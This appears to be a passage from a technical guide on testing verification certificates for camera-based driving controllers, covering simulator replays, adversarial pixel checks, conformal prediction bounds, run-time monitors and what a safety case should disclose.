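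A poor model can also produce images that lead to matching commands, as happened when the same researchers gave that penalty too much weight. The commands may then stop matching after the controller's next software update. If the commands match but the images don't, the tester should repeat the comparison with another controller.

### Counterexamples in the simulator

A verifier's counterexample is a generated image or a sequence of them, so it may result from a flaw in the generator. The tester should first rerun it with more precise arithmetic, as Akinwande and colleagues do with every simulated collision, and then run the simulator from the same vehicle state under the same conditions. If the car fails there too, the controller has a real problem; otherwise, the generator is probably at fault.

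If the simulated car fails from a state and under conditions that the certificate covers, the certificate is in doubt. The tester should therefore replay some certified cases as well as the counterexamples.

This is easy with a physical latent variable such as the sun's altitude, because a simulator has a setting for it. A simulator has no settings for SEVIN's eight latent variables, so a tester can only look for a recorded frame that resembles the counterexample. Ghalan and colleagues' counterexamples are also hard to reproduce, because CARLA can't vary the fog from one camera position to the next. But a tester could render a clear and a foggy image at every step and give the controller the required blend, which would test the images that the proof covers. Separate laps in thin rendered fog would show whether the blends are a fair substitute for rendered fog.

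A replay is useful only if the simulator produces the same lap twice. Ghalan and colleagues had to hold CARLA's time step constant, make each steering command take effect at the intended moment, and switch off background loading of texture detail. They drove three laps per case. They also checked that their verifier read the same frames the network received while driving, because a certificate for different frames would be irrelevant.

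### Failures near the certified set

The fourth check is to attack the certificate. A violation inside the certified set disproves the certificate or shows that rounding errors matter. Outside the set, the tester can try vehicle states just beyond the certified ones, latent values just beyond C, and small pixel changes to decoded images. Random sampling works well when only a few numbers vary, and Akinwande and colleagues found most of their failing trajectories that way. Pixel changes need an optimized attack because random patterns rarely do much harm.

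It helps to compare the smallest pixel change that breaks the limit with the distances from the first check. In the three-pixel example, changing each pixel by just over 0.033 can turn a certified left-hand command into a right-hand one, while the perturbed frame differs from its nearest decoded image by 0.1 in one pixel. If camera frames are typically farther from the decoder range than the smallest harmful change, being close to a certified image does not ensure that a frame's command stays within the limit.

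### A second latent model

A final check is to train another latent model from a different random start, preferably with a different architecture, and verify the same property of the same controller. If the verifier proves the property with one model and refutes it with the other, the verdict depends on the model and the certificate isn't reliable. An "undecided" result with the second model is less serious, because some generators lead to looser bounds.

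Akinwande and colleagues' two braking results have almost the same number of unsafe cells, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the camera model, because the image type and the network that estimates distance also changed.

Two models trained on the same clean recordings will probably omit the same foggy conditions. The second model should therefore be trained on separately recorded drives. Otherwise, agreement between the models will be weak evidence of what the certificate covers.

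### Turning held-out errors into a probability

The checks so far produce a list of errors on held-out frames. *Conformal prediction* turns such a list into a bound with a stated probability. Sort the k errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position

$$r=\lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil ,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new error will be no larger than this one with a probability of at least 1 − α. For 60 errors and α = 0.05, r is 58. The reason is simple: if the new error arises in the same way as the other 60, it is equally likely to take any of the 61 places in the combined order, and the chance that it falls in one of the lowest 58 is 58/61, or 95.1%. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. It does need enough data, at least 19 errors for a 95% bound and 999 for a 99.9% bound.

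In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) verified image-based controllers without a camera model. They trained small networks to imitate the controller using the vehicle's state instead of an image, and computed which states the system could reach when these networks steered it. They then ran the image-based controller and its imitators from the same starting points to get a conformal bound on the difference between their trajectories or, in a second version, between their commands. They widened the computed sets by this bound.

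The tests used a pendulum, the hill-climbing car and a pole balanced on a cart, with the starting states divided into 64, 72 and 625 cells respectively and 60 trajectories sampled in each cell. With several imitators per task, at least 97.9% of the cells declared safe were safe in simulation, against a target of 95%. A cell counted as safe in simulation if ten simulated runs from it all reached the goal. The trajectory version verified 72–79% of the safe cells, and the command version verified 27–72%.

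The conformal argument shows that, with 95% probability, the widened set contains one new trajectory from a random starting point. The paper's theorem is stronger than this argument supports, because it states that the set contains all trajectories of the image-based system at once with that probability. The 95% is also an average over possible samples. With only 60 trajectories, about one region in 19 will get a bound that covers fewer than 90% of new trajectories.

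The same calculation could supply SEVIN's missing value for ρ, the largest change in the command caused by reconstruction. An engineer would score each held-out drive by its largest |F(D(E(x))) − F(x)|. With 1,000 drives, the 951st smallest score is a value of ρ that holds throughout a new drive with 95% probability.

Scoring whole drives matters because successive frames resemble each other. An alternative is to compute a separate bound for each time step and divide the 5% among them, but for 90 steps this requires at least 1,799 trajectories and gives very cautious bounds. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each region of the state space its own bound, chosen so that all the bounds hold at the same time along a trajectory. Geng, Waite and colleagues tested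 this on the hill-climbing car, with a network that estimates the car's position from blurred images. They simulated 4,000 trajectories and kept half for testing.

For a target of 95%, the bounds held on 94.7–96.1% of the test trajectories, which is within the expected random variation. With seven regions, the computed sets of reachable positions were 21% smaller in total than with the best bounds that depended only on time, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48.

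### When future frames are different

Conformal prediction assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the old and new errors doesn't change their joint probability. In practice, future drives have to come from the same mixture of roads, weather and cameras as the held-out ones. Geng, Waite and colleagues describe their blur as a distribution shift, which is true for the network, since it was trained on images with different contrast levels but no blur. But the trajectories used to set the bounds had the same blur as the test trajectories, so the result doesn't show what would happen with stronger blur or with fog.

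An attacker breaks the assumption by choosing the frame for its effect on the controller. In the three-pixel example, the encoder E₁ reproduces every clean image exactly, so every held-out error is zero and the conformal bound is zero at any confidence level. But an attacker who raises the third pixel by 0.1 causes an error of 0.4. Adding attacked frames to the held-out set helps only if future attacks use the same method and occur as often as they do in that set.

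### What 1,000 clean results prove

Suppose a tester calls a frame a miss if its command differs from the decoded image's by more than the margin, and finds no miss in 1,000 independent held-out frames. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup>. Setting it equal to 5% gives the upper limit of 0.3% mentioned earlier, at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.30\%.$$

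At five frames a second, a vehicle processes 18,000 frames an hour, so this limit allows about 54 misses an hour. Lowering the limit to one miss an hour would take about 54,000 independent frames without a miss.

Video frames are not independent. If the 1,000 frames came from 20 drives and all 50 frames of a drive always passed or failed together, the tester would have only 20 independent results, and the upper limit would be 13.9%. The correct limit is normally between this figure and the one for 1,000 independent frames. Recording more drives therefore helps far more than taking more frames from each one.

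### Monitors that run in the vehicle

A run-time monitor checks each frame during the drive and warns if the certificate may not apply. SelfOracle, from 2020, trains an autoencoder on normal driving and warns when the autoencoder reconstructs a frame poorly. This catches large changes, but a faint adversarial pattern barely raises the reconstruction error.

More recent monitors look for unusual values inside the driving network. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested several on LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from seven cameras. They counted a frame as a failure if the mapped lanes were off by more than half a meter on average. They rated each monitor by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good frame, so guessing would get 0.5.

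| Information used by the monitor | Score |
|---|---|
| How unusual the internal values are | 0.636–0.729 |
| Internal values, after training on known failures | 0.780 |
| Only the network's output | 0.825 |
| Output and internal values | 0.811 |

The best monitor of unusual values flagged 16% of the frames, but the average error on the remaining frames was only 5.6% lower than on the full set. Even with the monitor that used the output, 23% of the remaining frames were failures after it rejected the riskiest 40%. Unfamiliar frames are evidently not the same as badly processed ones, so a monitor designed to detect one kind detects the other poorly.

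Training a detector on known attacks gives much better results. Sahu and colleagues built a detector that compares three overlapping camera views with one another and with the previous frame. It made no errors on 2,670 attacked and 1,780 clean samples from CARLA. Two detectors based on kernel principal component analysis look for unusual images without learning specific attacks. They recognized all the blurred frames but labeled at least 99% of the clean frames as electromagnetic interference.

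The perfect score is limited evidence that the detector is reliable. The detector had trained on the same three attacks, and all test samples came from one route. Even if the 1,780 clean samples were independent, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 0.17%, or about 120 false alarms an hour at 20 frames a second. Sahu and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't know about the detector. They argue that adapting to it would require implausibly precise sound or radio signals, but that argument doesn't apply to their third attack, which alters the image data directly.

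Other monitors predict accidents instead of detecting unfamiliar images. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes one for Baidu's Apollo driving system that warns of a collision a median of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds ahead. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it increased the detection rate for dangerous frames by up to 37.8 percentage points. At five frames a second, that false-positive rate would mean up to 900 false warnings an hour, although many would come in clusters. Such a monitor can catch failures whatever their cause, but it doesn't show whether the certificate covers the current frame.

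For some certificates, a monitor can answer that question exactly. Suppose the proof covers a pixel ball of radius r around every decoded image. The vehicle encodes each frame, checks that the latent value lies in C, and checks that no pixel differs from the reconstruction by more than r. A frame that passes is in the certified set, so its command is within the proved limits even if an attacker made the frame. In the three-pixel example, the monitor would reject the attacked frame. An attacker can still cause false alarms, but the main obstacle is that ordinary frames would cause them too, because current decoders' reconstructions differ from camera images by far more than the radius that verifiers can handle.

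### Use in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to Ghalan and colleagues, the standard ISO 21448 addresses hazards that remain when nothing has malfunctioned, and ISO/PAS 8800 extends the safety argument to AI components. A network that steers a car out of its lane in fog is a hazard of the kind ISO 21448 addresses, because every part of the car may be working as built. Ghalan and colleagues argue that both standards rely on an enumeration that is difficult to produce for end-to-end networks.

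A certificate can support one step in the argument that a car keeps its lane in fog, by proving that the steering error stays within a tolerance on the perturbation set. The engineer also needs coverage tests showing that the set represents the fog the camera will record, and closed-loop evidence that the tolerance keeps the car in its lane. Although the proof may be certain, the claim about fog is no stronger than the coverage tests. For frames outside the set, the engineer needs a separate plan, such as a monitor and a safe way to stop.

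Proofs are appealing because road testing requires so much driving. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that, where one fatal accident occurs per 662 million kilometers, demonstrating an improvement would take about 6.62 billion kilometers of test driving. A certificate for one simulated road at 20 miles per hour doesn't replace that driving, but engineers can use the undecided cells and counterexamples to choose which speeds, distances and weather to test next. Verification also has to be repeated for each type of road. Ghalan and colleagues got different results for arterial roads and highways, and they conclude that nothing carries over automatically.

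### What a certificate should disclose

- The perturbation set: its formula or latent region, the range of every free number, and whether conditions can change between frames.
- The model: the exact controller and generator, the verifier and its handling of rounding, and any component that differs from the one in the vehicle.
- The training data: the roads, weather, cameras and perturbations behind each network, and which recordings the developers held out.
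- The tolerance: the proved range of commands or positions, the limit it has to meet, and the speed, lane width and reaction time behind that limit.
- The undecided cells: how many there are, where they lie, and whether the verifier failed on them or never tried.
- The coverage tests: image distances and command differences on held-out frames, with the largest values as well as the averages, the number of separate drives, and the results of replays and attacks.
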